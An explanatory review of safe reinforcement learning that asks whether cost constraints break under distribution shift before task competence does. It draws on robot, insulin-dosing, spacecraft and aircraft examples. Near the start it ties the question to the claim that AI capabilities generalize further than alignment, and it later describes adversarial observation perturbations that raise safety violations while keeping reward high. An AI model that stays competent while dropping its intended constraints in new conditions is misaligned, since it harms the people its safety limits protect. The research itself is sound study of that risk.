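# Whether safety constraints generalize less reliably than task competence under distribution shift

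## Constrained agents and the four ways they can respond to change

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually adopts behaviour that earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures the harm the agent causes, and sets a limit on it. Engineers often train such an agent in a simulator and then use it where conditions differ. One thesis is that safety generalizes to new conditions less reliably than competence, so the agent continues to do its task but no longer does it safely. The rival views are that competence fails first, or that both fail together.

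Many readers care about this question because of a broader claim that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment, the trained tendency to pursue what the developers intended. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) predicted that once AI systems work well far outside their training conditions, their alignment will fail to follow. A later review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further.

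There is less evidence on the narrower thesis than one might expect. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) note in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that research on how agents cope with new conditions has mainly measured reward.

### Reward, cost and the budget

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a warehouse. It earns one point of reward for each metre of progress and incurs one unit of cost for each contact with a shelf, a pallet or a person. One delivery is an episode. The robot's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions, given its current situation, or state. Its return is the total reward over an episode and measures its competence. A completed delivery on a 100-metre route has a return of 100. If the operator tolerates an average of one contact in five deliveries, the cost budget, *d*, is 0.2.

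The standard model of this arrangement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function *r*, a cost function *c*, and the budget. The best policy π solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

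$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

*J* is the expected return and *C* the expected cost, averaged over the randomness of both the environment and the policy. Most papers also multiply later rewards and costs by a discount factor slightly below one. If *C* exceeds the budget *d*, the difference is the overshoot. An exercise in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares two policies under a budget of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy for its higher return, but only the second is admissible under the constraint because the first exceeds the budget.

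One could try to get the same result by folding harm into the reward, at minus 100 points per collision, say. The trouble, as Bista explains, is that the agent may still collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere, or if the designer has misjudged the size of the penalty. A common remedy is to let training find the size. The agent then maximizes

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price in reward of one unit of cost. As training goes on, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and corrects the price, with η as a small step size:

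$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

Suppose squeezing through a tight gap between two shelves gets the robot, on average, 6 metres further before its time runs out, but adds 0.4 contacts. With a penalty of 10 points per contact, the robot loses 4 points and gains 6 for the extra distance, so it keeps using the gap. Contacts stay above the limit, and the penalty rises. Once the penalty passes 15, the robot loses more points than it gains and learns to go around. If contacts later fall below the limit, the penalty falls again. In practice, this process is not smooth. The policy stays over the limit for longer if the penalty changes too slowly, and becomes too timid to be useful if it changes too fast. The method also doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within the limit during training.

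The penalty weight affects the policy only during training. Training produces a fixed policy whose cost stays near or below *d* in the nominal environment, the unchanged one where the robot trained. If contacts become more frequent in another environment, nothing raises the penalty weight again.

### What the limit applies to

"Safe" has several formal meanings. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common ones, and three of them are enough for most purposes. The CMDP above limits average cost. A different constraint limits the violation probability, the chance that an episode contains at least one unsafe event:

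$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}\big] \le \delta.$$

The strictest of the three applies at every single step, with certainty:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[c_t \le \xi\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Two robots can look identical under one of these limits and very different under another. Suppose each makes 100 deliveries. Robot A touches something once in each of 20 deliveries. Robot B has 98 clean deliveries, and in each of the other two it jams against a pallet and bumps it ten times. Both average 0.2 contacts per delivery. The violation probability is 20 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B, and neither meets a rule of no contact at any step. If B then moves to a slicker floor where each jam lasts twice as long, its average doubles to 0.4 contacts, twice the budget, but its violation probability stays at 2 per cent, so whether safety has failed depends on which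 limit the operator had in mind.

If each unsafe event has a cost of one and later costs count in full, the expected number of events is at least the probability of one or more events. A budget of 0.2 therefore also guarantees that at most a fifth of deliveries involve a contact, but a budget of one or more places no useful limit on that share. Stricter limits usually reduce reward because fewer policies satisfy them. Limits on violation probability are also hard to optimize directly, and Wachi and colleagues find that most work on them relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Many of the best-known algorithms use average cost.

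### Kinds of change

A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the mechanisms behind a single step of interaction, such as the one that produces the next state or the one that produces the agent's observation. A shift requires at least one mechanism to change. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule make every moment look different, but there is no shift until the rule changes and they start moving two cells. For the delivery robot, the kinds that matter are these:

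- Dynamics: the wheels are worn or the floor is wet, so the same command produces a different motion.
- Layout: shelves, obstacles and starting points are in new places.
- Observation: the warehouse is the same, but the camera is dirty or the light is dim.
- Population: the people (or patients, or customers) differ from those in training.
- Episode length: the route is longer.

When the population shifts, the dynamics often change in ways the agent cannot see. Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, then tested the policies on new patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin. Policies that had met safety requirements on the training patients frequently violated them on the new ones, across three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups.

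Episode length is easy to overlook, but a longer episode can put an agent over its budget even if its behaviour doesn't change. A robot that averages 0.2 contacts per 100 metres will average one contact on a 500-metre route. If the budget is still the 0.2 contacts set for a 100-metre route, that is five times the limit. The return also rises fivefold.

A result for one kind of shift is weak evidence about the others. Wibowo and colleagues found, in benchmark results and in their own small grid-world experiments, that the ranking of methods varied with which component had changed. This limitation applies equally to evidence for and against the claim that safety constraints generalize less reliably than task competence.

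Zero-shot transfer, a term from robotics, means using a trained policy in a new environment without further training. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes it as an adaptation budget of zero.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a simulator and the physical system it models. Simulators rarely model batteries, for instance, so a real robot's motors may be weaker than expected when the voltage drops. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this gap from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's expected return between simulator and reality. A robust policy can have a small performance gap even when the sim-to-real gap is large. The paper's formula covers only return, but the same subtraction works for cost, and much of the dispute is about whether the difference in return or the difference in cost is larger.

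Domain randomization trains a policy across many simulator settings, with different masses, frictions or delays, so that it tolerates variation. This alone does not make transfer safe, because the budget then applies to an average over simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average can underestimate the real-world value. For example, if the delivery robot averages 0.1 contacts in each of nine dry-floor simulators and 1.1 in one slippery-floor simulator, its overall average exactly meets its budget of 0.2, but it would exceed that budget on a real floor as slippery as the simulated one.

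### Four outcomes

After a shift, the robot may be competent and safe, making its deliveries and keeping its contacts within the limit. It may be competent but unsafe, delivering on time but hitting shelves on the way. It may be incompetent but safe, for example if it stands still at the loading dock. Or it may be both incompetent and unsafe, getting lost among the shelves and hitting them. If the thesis is right, competent but unsafe robots will be common. If competence tends to fail first, incompetent but safe robots should be common instead. If competence and safety tend to fail together, robots that are both incompetent and unsafe should be common.

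How often a robot can fail harmlessly depends on the type of robot. A wheeled robot has passive safety because stopping is usually enough to prevent harm, whereas a walking robot needs active safety because it must keep balancing to avoid a fall.

Several recent robot benchmarks sort every run into these four categories. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced 66 simulated manipulation scenarios with nearby hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects. It recorded whether the robot finished the task in each run and whether it crossed any hard safety limit. The results for the four main policies were as follows.

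| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

Unsafe failure is more common than unsafe success in every row, and the weaker policies are also more dangerous. *SafeManip* (2026) similarly reports that in each situation where safety was at stake, failed runs were roughly 1.7 to 7 times as likely to involve a violation as successful runs. In most safe failures, the robot still acts. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), the share of safe failures with no external contact force was zero in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite, and never above 7.2 per cent.

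When the language model GPT-5 planned tasks for robots in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), it had the highest success rate of the models tested, but 41 per cent of its runs were both successful and unsafe.

These figures are still a poor test of the thesis. Most of the policies they describe never had a cost budget, and a large share of unsafe successes means little without knowing the share before the shift. Lyu and colleagues changed conditions step by step in ten of their scenarios. Rearranging the scene did the most damage. Degrading the camera images raised the measured risk before the success rate had fully collapsed. This resembles the predicted pattern, but the success rate in that comparison counts only safe successes, so it cannot show whether task competence held up.

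The word "safe" can also mislead, because a run counts as unsafe in the benchmarks if it contains even one violation, whereas a CMDP budget applies to a policy's average over runs. A delivery robot with one contact in every fifth run is within its budget, but a fifth of its runs would still fall in the unsafe boxes.

### Three versions of the thesis

People who claim that safety generalizes worse than competence may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

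The most modest claim is that, after a shift, agents breach their budgets more often than they fail their tasks. Suppose the delivery robot works in fifty new warehouses. In each of them, its cost rises from 0.20 to 0.21 and its return drops from 100 to 70, while the operator counts any return above 60 as a working service. The robot is over budget in all fifty and fails its task in none, so the claim is true. Yet most people would say that it had lost far more skill than safety. The count depends on where the budget and the pass mark are set, and training often leaves a policy close to its budget, while nothing keeps it close to the pass mark.

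A stronger claim is that safety declines more than competence on a fair scale, but it is difficult to choose that scale. Suppose a robot's return falls from 100 to 95 while its cost, the average number of contacts per delivery, rises from 0.2 to 0.3, with never more than one contact in a delivery. The return has fallen by 5 per cent and the cost has risen by 50 per cent. But the share of deliveries without a contact has fallen from 80 to 70 per cent, a drop of one eighth. The same decline in safety therefore appears as a change of 50 per cent or 12.5 per cent, depending on the measure.

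The most ambitious claim is that safety is harder to generalize because it is safety. It would also lend the most support to the broader claim about alignment. Even a large loss of safety, measured fairly, would not establish it, because contacts are rare events under a tight limit, and rarity or tightness might explain the whole loss. A proper test would give the robot a second limit on something harmless, such as crossing a painted line, and make those crossings just as rare and the limit just as tight. If the robot breaks that limit as readily as the limit on contacts when it changes warehouses, the cause is rare events and tight limits, and safety as such has little to do with it.

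## The case that safety constraints fail first

Several papers come close to the thesis without arguing for it in general. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), by Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, presents a training method that protects the constraint but not the return. They think it is especially useful where a change in the environment should hurt the constraint much more than the return. This limits the thesis to such environments and leaves open how common they are. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes existing methods for assuming that constraints stay valid after deployment, but does not compare constraints with competence.

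Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) compare two kinds of safety limit in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*. In their view, a mismatch between simulator and reality does gradual damage when the limit applies to total cost, but the damage may be sudden when the agent has to stay inside a safe region at every step.

Kwon and colleagues come closest to stating this case outright. They coined the term "safety generalization gap" for their diabetes results and called it a structural limitation of enforcing constraints during training. Seven of their eight algorithms met targets for time in the healthy glucose range and for a clinical risk score on the training patients, but all seven missed both targets on new patients. However, keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement, so these results don't show which failed first.

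The reasons to expect safety to fail first come mostly from narrower work on how training handles cost.

### No room under the budget

When unsafe behavior earns more reward, training for reward pushes a policy to use its whole safety budget. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.2 contacts per delivery on average. A cautious policy has a return of 80 and makes 0.1 contacts per delivery, while a reckless one has a return of 100 and makes 0.6. If the robot follows the cautious policy but switches to the reckless one at random for one delivery in five, it averages 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 contacts, which uses the whole budget, and its return rises from 80 to 84.

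The same trick improves any policy whose expected cost is below the budget *d*, so no such policy can be the best. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. If some policy meets the budget but no policy with the highest possible return does, then every best policy under the constraint has an expected cost of exactly *d*. Learning can reach this point quickly. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), a program chose among controllers while limiting their average overrun past a target. With limits of 1, 1.5 and 2 cm, the average overrun settled at the limit within a few thousand rounds.

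Now let the environment change by a small amount ε. To first order,

$$C(\varepsilon) \approx d + \varepsilon\, C'(0), \qquad J(\varepsilon) \approx J(0) + \varepsilon\, J'(0).$$

Because the cost starts at its budget, any change that makes εC′(0) positive pushes it over, however small the change. If the new floor is as likely to be slightly grippier as slightly slicker, about half of changes will do this. The return also moves in proportion to ε, but it starts above its threshold. With a pass mark of 60, the robot's return can drop from 84 to 61 and the robot still passes.

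Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) make this argument explicitly in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a problem "tempting" if some policy could get a higher return by breaking the safety limit. They prove that the best permitted policy in such a problem is exactly at that limit, and conclude that it is vulnerable to perturbed observations. They also note that any policy with a higher return than the best permitted one must break the limit, so a sensor fault that raises a robot's return above that level makes the robot unsafe.

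Researchers added small errors to the observations of simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots, choosing the errors that would maximize return, the total task reward. Cost, which measures safety violations, rose in all six tasks, while return rose in four and fell sharply in the other two. In one task, a car had to run fast between two boundaries. Its cost rose from almost zero to 184 per episode, and its return rose from 561 to 625.

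An adversary produced these numbers by choosing errors meant to keep return high. A different attack, designed to change the robots' actions as much as possible, cut return but did little to raise cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss of return may have kept the robots away from dangerous areas. So whether safety or task performance fails first can depend on the direction of the change. The jump from nearly zero to 184 is also far too large for a thin margin to explain fully.

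An obvious reply to this argument is that engineers can leave a margin. Suppose a shift changes the cost by a normally distributed amount with mean zero. If the cost starts at its limit, the chance of a breach is 50 per cent. A margin of one standard deviation reduces that to 16 per cent, and a margin of two reduces it to about 2 per cent. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that a small enough change cannot break a constraint that has slack.

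There are several ways to build in the margin. *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026) plans a car's path with a simplified model and tightens each limit by at least the model's error, which guarantees that the car stays within the original limits. The margin grows with the square of the car's speed and with the curvature of its path. As and colleagues instead add a penalty to the cost function wherever randomized simulators give different predictions of what will happen next, so the policy learns to avoid situations that the simulators cannot predict well.

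Some policies also have an unintended safety margin. Fan and colleagues report that standard training methods often produce policies that stay well within the budget, and they designed a method to move these policies back to the limit and gain the reward they had missed.

Margins reduce return, though. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves that stricter thresholds give better bounds on violations but worse bounds on lost reward. When Liu and colleagues trained the car against worst-case errors, its cost under attack fell from 184 to almost zero, while its normal return fell only from 561 to 506. On a circular course, the same training cut a car's return from 447 to 270. A margin may also be gone by the time the agent needs it. The algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) starts with a cautious margin and shrinks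 it as it learns. That makes sense if the only danger is not knowing the training environment, but it leaves little protection in a different one.

The argument from tight budgets supports only the weaker claim that agents breach budgets more often than they fail tasks. It gives no reason to think that safety declines more than competence. A limit unrelated to safety, such as one on how often an agent crosses a painted line, would be just as fragile if training brought the policy as close to it.

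### Choosing policies by their estimated cost

Some policies exceed their cost budget in deployment because their true expected cost was always above it. Engineers cannot observe that cost directly, so they estimate it from a limited number of episodes and keep the policies that appear to meet the budget.

Suppose they train 50 policies, each with a true cost of 27, under a budget of 25. The estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The chance that any one policy appears safe is

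$$\Pr[\hat C \le 25] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{25-27}{3}\right) \approx 0.25,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Twelve or thirteen policies pass, and every one of them violates the budget. Their estimated costs average about 23, so an engineer who deploys one of them will see its cost rise by nearly 4 even if the environment stays exactly the same. An engineer who picks the safest-looking of the 50 will typically have an estimate near 20 and see a rise of about 7.

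This looks like a failure to generalize when someone compares the training figures with performance in deployment, but it isn't one. An experiment on distribution shift therefore needs a new measurement of cost in the nominal environment after the engineers have chosen a policy. Collecting more data at the selection stage also helps: with nine times as many episodes per policy, the standard deviation falls to 1, and only about one policy in 50 passes by mistake.

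*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect during training. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the future cost of each action. The policy then favours actions with low predictions, which are often low because they are wrong. Even if the critic's errors average zero over all actions, it therefore tends to underestimate the cost of the actions the policy prefers. In the paper's tests, a standard algorithm that reuses old data severely underestimated cost and often exceeded its cost limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) also identifies underestimated cost as a key cause of violations during training.

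Wu and colleagues also explain why such errors do more damage to safety. A reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, so if it overstates every return by 10 points, the robot makes the same choices. But training compares the cost critic's estimate with a fixed budget. If the critic understates every cost by 0.1 contacts, a policy with 0.25 contacts per delivery appears to meet a budget of 0.2, and the algorithm lowers the Lagrange multiplier when it should raise it. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws the same contrast for agents that learn only from recorded data.

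But selection inflates estimated return as well. If 50 policies all have a true return of 84 and the error is again 3, the best-looking one will appear to earn about 91, and it will do worse than estimated, just as the safest-looking one did. Return can also have a threshold. If the operator requires a return of 60 and all 50 policies have a true return of 58, a quarter of them will appear to pass and all of those will fail. So the asymmetry arises because training brings cost close to a hard budget, as in the first argument. Engineers can also deliberately raise the cost estimate to offset the effect of selection. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and use their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. This improved compliance, though it also rules out some safe policies.

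### A price fitted to one environment

The Lagrange multiplier normally stops adjusting when training ends, so the penalty it sets may be wrong for a new environment. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that suitable multipliers depend on the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which a shift in dynamics changes.

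The best multiplier, or weight on the safety constraint, can vary greatly. In the controller-selection experiments of *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, it rose from 0.11 to 6.04 as the limit tightened from 2 cm to 0.5 cm. A distribution shift to a floor that makes every manoeuvre more dangerous has a similar effect, even if the limit stays the same, because the robot must give up more reward to stay within its budget.

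Suppose the delivery robot finished training with a penalty of 16 points per contact. Cutting a certain corner gains it 3 metres and adds 0.1 contacts, so the robot earns 3 points, loses 1.6, and learns to cut the corner. On a wet floor, cutting it adds 0.5 contacts, which would lose 8 points even if the penalty stayed at 16. A robot still in training would soon stop cutting the corner, but the finished policy keeps doing it.

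*Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, describes a fixed penalty as a multiplier with an update step of zero. In its example, a fixed penalty either left the constraint violated or reduced accuracy by meeting it by more than necessary. An outdated penalty can thus be too high as well as too low. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft with a penalty for casualties. When they weighted the penalty five times as heavily as the reward, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. An agent whose penalty is too high for its surroundings would be safe but incompetent, contrary to the thesis.

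One result from Mankowitz and colleagues, on a single task, suggests that this problem is separate from the lack of a margin. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on the speed of its joints. For the two algorithms that did not account for possible changes to the constraint, the multiplier soon fell to zero because the policies met the limit without any penalty. The same policies complied poorly when the walker's thighs were a different length. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a multiplier of zero at the optimum means the constraint has slack. These policies therefore probably had slack during training, but the shift broke the constraint anyway. With the multiplier at zero, training had not pushed them to be any safer.

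The multiplier can keep changing after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes both the state and the multiplier as input, so it learns to act under many values of the multiplier. In deployment, the agent acts for a set number of steps, compares its results with the requirements, adjusts the multiplier and continues. They prove that its long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them by a margin, the rewards are bounded and the measurements are unbiased. Some tasks need a multiplier that changes. For example, no fixed set of multipliers guarantees that a robot will learn to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions.

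The proof assumes that the agent's policy is optimal for each penalty in the environment where it acts. This may be false after a shift, although a higher penalty should still usually make the agent more careful.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the penalty for unsafe behavior after every episode of a deployment, without retraining. The penalty starts at zero in each deployment and rises only after the harm in an episode exceeds a set limit. The agent therefore has to do some harm before it corrects itself, which may be acceptable for a scraped pallet but not for an injured person. The method also needs a person or system to measure harm during deployment.

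### Too few costs to learn from

The delivery robot earns a point of reward for each metre but touches something only once in five deliveries. In 1,000 deliveries of 100 metres, it receives about 100,000 points of reward and 200 units of cost. This imbalance grows as training succeeds. A robot that improves from two contacts per delivery to 0.2 loses nine tenths of its examples of harm, while its examples of progress become more frequent. If the policy settles at its cost budget, the decline stops there, but with a budget of zero, a perfectly trained robot would get no further examples of harm.

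*AutoCost* (2023) observes that costs that appear only when an agent violates a constraint pose the same problem as rare rewards, a long-standing difficulty in reinforcement learning. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) adds that these rare signals can make learning slow or even unstable.

Scarce safety data could also hurt generalization. If 195 of the robot's 200 contacts involved shelves and five involved people, it has learned a lot about shelves and very little about people, and the difference will show in a busier warehouse. Giving safety penalties more weight does not necessarily help. An agent that learns from a model of its surroundings may predict a penalty of zero for a kind of accident it has never seen, and multiplying zero by a larger weight still gives zero.

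Experiments by Shmueli and Shperberg fit this argument. In StarCraft, a cost arises only when a team loses a unit. No method met a limit of zero casualties in the training allowed, and their own method met only five of twelve looser limits. In a second benchmark, simulated robots incurred a cost at every step above a speed limit, and all three methods in the main comparison ended within their cost limits. But the two benchmarks differ in many ways besides how often costs arise, and both tested the methods in the training environment, not under distribution shift.

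Whether costs are rarer than rewards depends on how the designer defines them. If the delivery robot earned one point per completed delivery instead of one per metre, it would collect at most 1,000 points in 1,000 deliveries, compared with 200 contacts. A speed limit can produce costs at nearly every step.

Designers can also fill in a sparse cost. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads safety feedback on whole recorded runs over the individual steps. This gives the agent far more to learn from without changing the total for each run or the best policy. A cruder method is to penalize the agent for every step that takes it closer to a hazard. In *AutoCost*, this quickly brought one standard algorithm to zero violations but lowered its reward. Several other hand-designed costs also failed to combine zero violations with a satisfactory reward.

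## The case that competence fails first, or that both fail together

The opposing view is that an agent's competence can fail before its safety does, or that both can fail together. A delivery robot that recognizes nothing in its new warehouse may stop, which prevents deliveries but also avoids collisions. If a robot needs the lost skill to stay upright, it fails at both the task and safety.

### Where doing nothing is safe

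In many benchmarks, a robot that stands still commits almost no safety violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025) used tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments, where the violations were touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region and breaking a speed limit. A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), also limits how high an agent may rise and which limbs may touch the ground. A robot that starts in a permitted place and stays there will rarely break any of these rules, however slippery the floor. No single action completes deliveries in every warehouse, so the robot has no similar default for the task.

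Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that doing nothing is often safe under every version of the dynamics they consider, but useless. Their method extends one by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*. An agent called the guide trains in a simulator that supplies costs but no task reward. The guide then helps a second agent, the student, learn the real task safely by taking over after the student incurs its first cost in an episode. Without a task reward, a guide would probably learn to stand still, so both methods give it a bonus for moving.

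Yang and colleagues proved that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task, provided the dynamics that matter for safety are the same in both. Zubia and colleagues replace that condition with three weaker assumptions:

- The same actions are available in both environments.
- Some mapping turns real states into simulator states and discards only information that has no bearing on future cost, such as the position of the goal. It must also keep bounded sets of dynamics bounded.
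- The possible real dynamics differ from one another by a limited amount.

If the simulator's cost budget is also no larger than the real one, then some distance δ exists with the following property. A guide that stays within budget under all dynamics *P* with

$$\lVert P - P_{\text{sim}} \rVert \le \delta$$

also stays within budget under all the possible real dynamics. The proof chooses δ large enough for this region to contain every real possibility. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a guide exists, and for a large δ there may be none. But if some action always has zero cost, a guide that repeats it satisfies the theorem, whatever the value of δ.

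In experiments by Zubia and colleagues, the guides did not fall back on that action. The researchers trained a small simulated robot in three layouts, where most guides learned to stay safe. They then tested the guides under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with each set between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. The table compares guides trained normally with guides trained with random noise mixed into their actions, at a noise weight of 0.29.

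| Layout | Budget | Average cost, no noise | Worst cost, no noise | Average cost, noise | Worst cost, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 316.7 | 805.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 268.6 | 862.6 | 18.1 | 95.7 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 89.3 | 536.9 | 168.2 | 859.0 |

Zubia and colleagues warn that they tested only one batch of guides, so the figures cannot establish which noise level works best. Any of these guides could have met its budget by standing still. But training had rewarded them for moving, as a task would, and they kept moving when the dynamics changed. A neural network produces some command in every state, and nothing ensures that it will command the robot to stop in an unfamiliar one. An engineer can add a monitor that stops the robot, but then the safety comes from the monitor. The experiment also doesn't show which fails first, because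 the table has no matching figures for return.

A safe guide did not always make the student safe either. The noise-trained guide in the one-hazard layout met its budget under all 64 combinations. But under the worst of them, a student with this guide had 195 per cent more cost in its first round of training than a student learning from scratch. On average across all 64, the guide reduced the student's cost by 19 per cent.

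### Where doing nothing is dangerous

Spacecraft engineers define passive and active safety precisely. Starek, Schmerling and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*, consider a craft approaching another in orbit. Its path is passively safe if the craft could shut off all its thrusters at any moment and still miss its target. The path is actively safe if the craft could still steer clear using the thrusters that worked after a failure.

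Passive safety is easier to check, because each moment has only one unpowered path. For active safety, a planner with *K* thrusters that must tolerate up to *F* failures has to check

$$\sum_{f=0}^{F}\binom{K}{f}$$

cases at each moment. With 12 thrusters and up to two failures, that is 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 cases. Even passive safety takes planning here, since a drifting spacecraft is safe only if it was already on a safe path. The requirement can also change during a task. As *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) explains, NASA's convention for approaching the International Space Station demands passive safety in one phase and active safety in another.

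On the ground, a robot can be passively safe and still cause an accident. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, call a robot passively safe if it is always stationary when a collision happens, so that the other party must have run into it. They point out that such a robot may stop where nobody can avoid it. Suppose a car stops on a motorway just past a bend, where drivers can see it from only 60 metres away. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, needs

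$$30 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 86 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, and hits the stationary car at about 20 metres per second. Driverless cars that stall in traffic create the same kind of danger. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must also leave others enough room to brake. They also prove separately that their safe robots can reach a goal, because a proof of safety alone would hold for a robot that never moved.

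A policy that doses insulin has no safe default action either. Too much insulin is dangerous, but without any, the patient's blood glucose keeps rising. A shield, a filter that rejects unsafe actions, therefore can't just cut the power, as it could on a warehouse robot. Kwon and colleagues added a shield that used learned models of the patient's response to predict what each action would do. It restored some of the safety their policies had lost, and increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13 to 14 per cent for the stronger algorithms.

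### When safety and the task need the same skill

Some aircraft cannot stay in the air without constant corrections from a computer. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein (2003)) describes one of them, the experimental X-29. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so any upward movement of the nose produced a force that pushed the nose up further. In some flight conditions, an uncorrected error grew roughly as $e^{6t}$, with *t* in seconds, so it was about 20 times as large after half a second. If the controller of such an aircraft fails, Stein writes, "you eject or you die."

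The skill that keeps this aircraft safe is the skill that lets it fly its mission, and the same margin protects both. Stein estimated that margin with a classical result called Bode's integral. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, writes out a formula for Stein's simplified model. It gives the best achievable stability margin, a measure of how far the controlled aircraft is from losing control, as

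$$m = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

Here *p* is the rate at which uncorrected errors grow, Ω₁ is the highest frequency at which the aircraft follows commands well, and Ωₐ is the highest frequency at which its hardware responds predictably. Stein's values for the X-29 were 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, which give a margin of 0.58. With *p* = 0, the margin would be 0.93. If the X-29 had to follow commands well up to 10 radians per second instead of 3, its margin would fall to 0.49. Grauer, who adapted the analysis for NASA's X-59, agrees with its general lesson but disputes how Stein arrived at the value of 40 for Ωₐ.

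Designers who pursue performance therefore use up the stability margin that lets a system tolerate change, much as a policy that maximizes return uses up its cost budget. The delivery robot still delivers parcels when it exceeds its budget, but an aircraft that exceeds its stability margin can neither follow its route nor stay safe.

The loss can also be sudden. An aircraft's control surfaces have a maximum speed, which limits the disturbances its controller can recover from. Stein simulated the X-29, an unstable aircraft, and gave its controller larger and larger commands. The controller worked until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and then a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen, also unstable, crashed on landing in 1989. Stein cites press reports that attributed the crash to how the control software behaved at this speed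 limit, with no fault found in the hardware.

Walking robots have a similar problem. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) trained a robot with limits on torso tilt of 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. The limits were meant to prevent falls that could break its motors. Falls also interrupted the task, since the robot needed more than 12 seconds to get up, longer than a whole training run.

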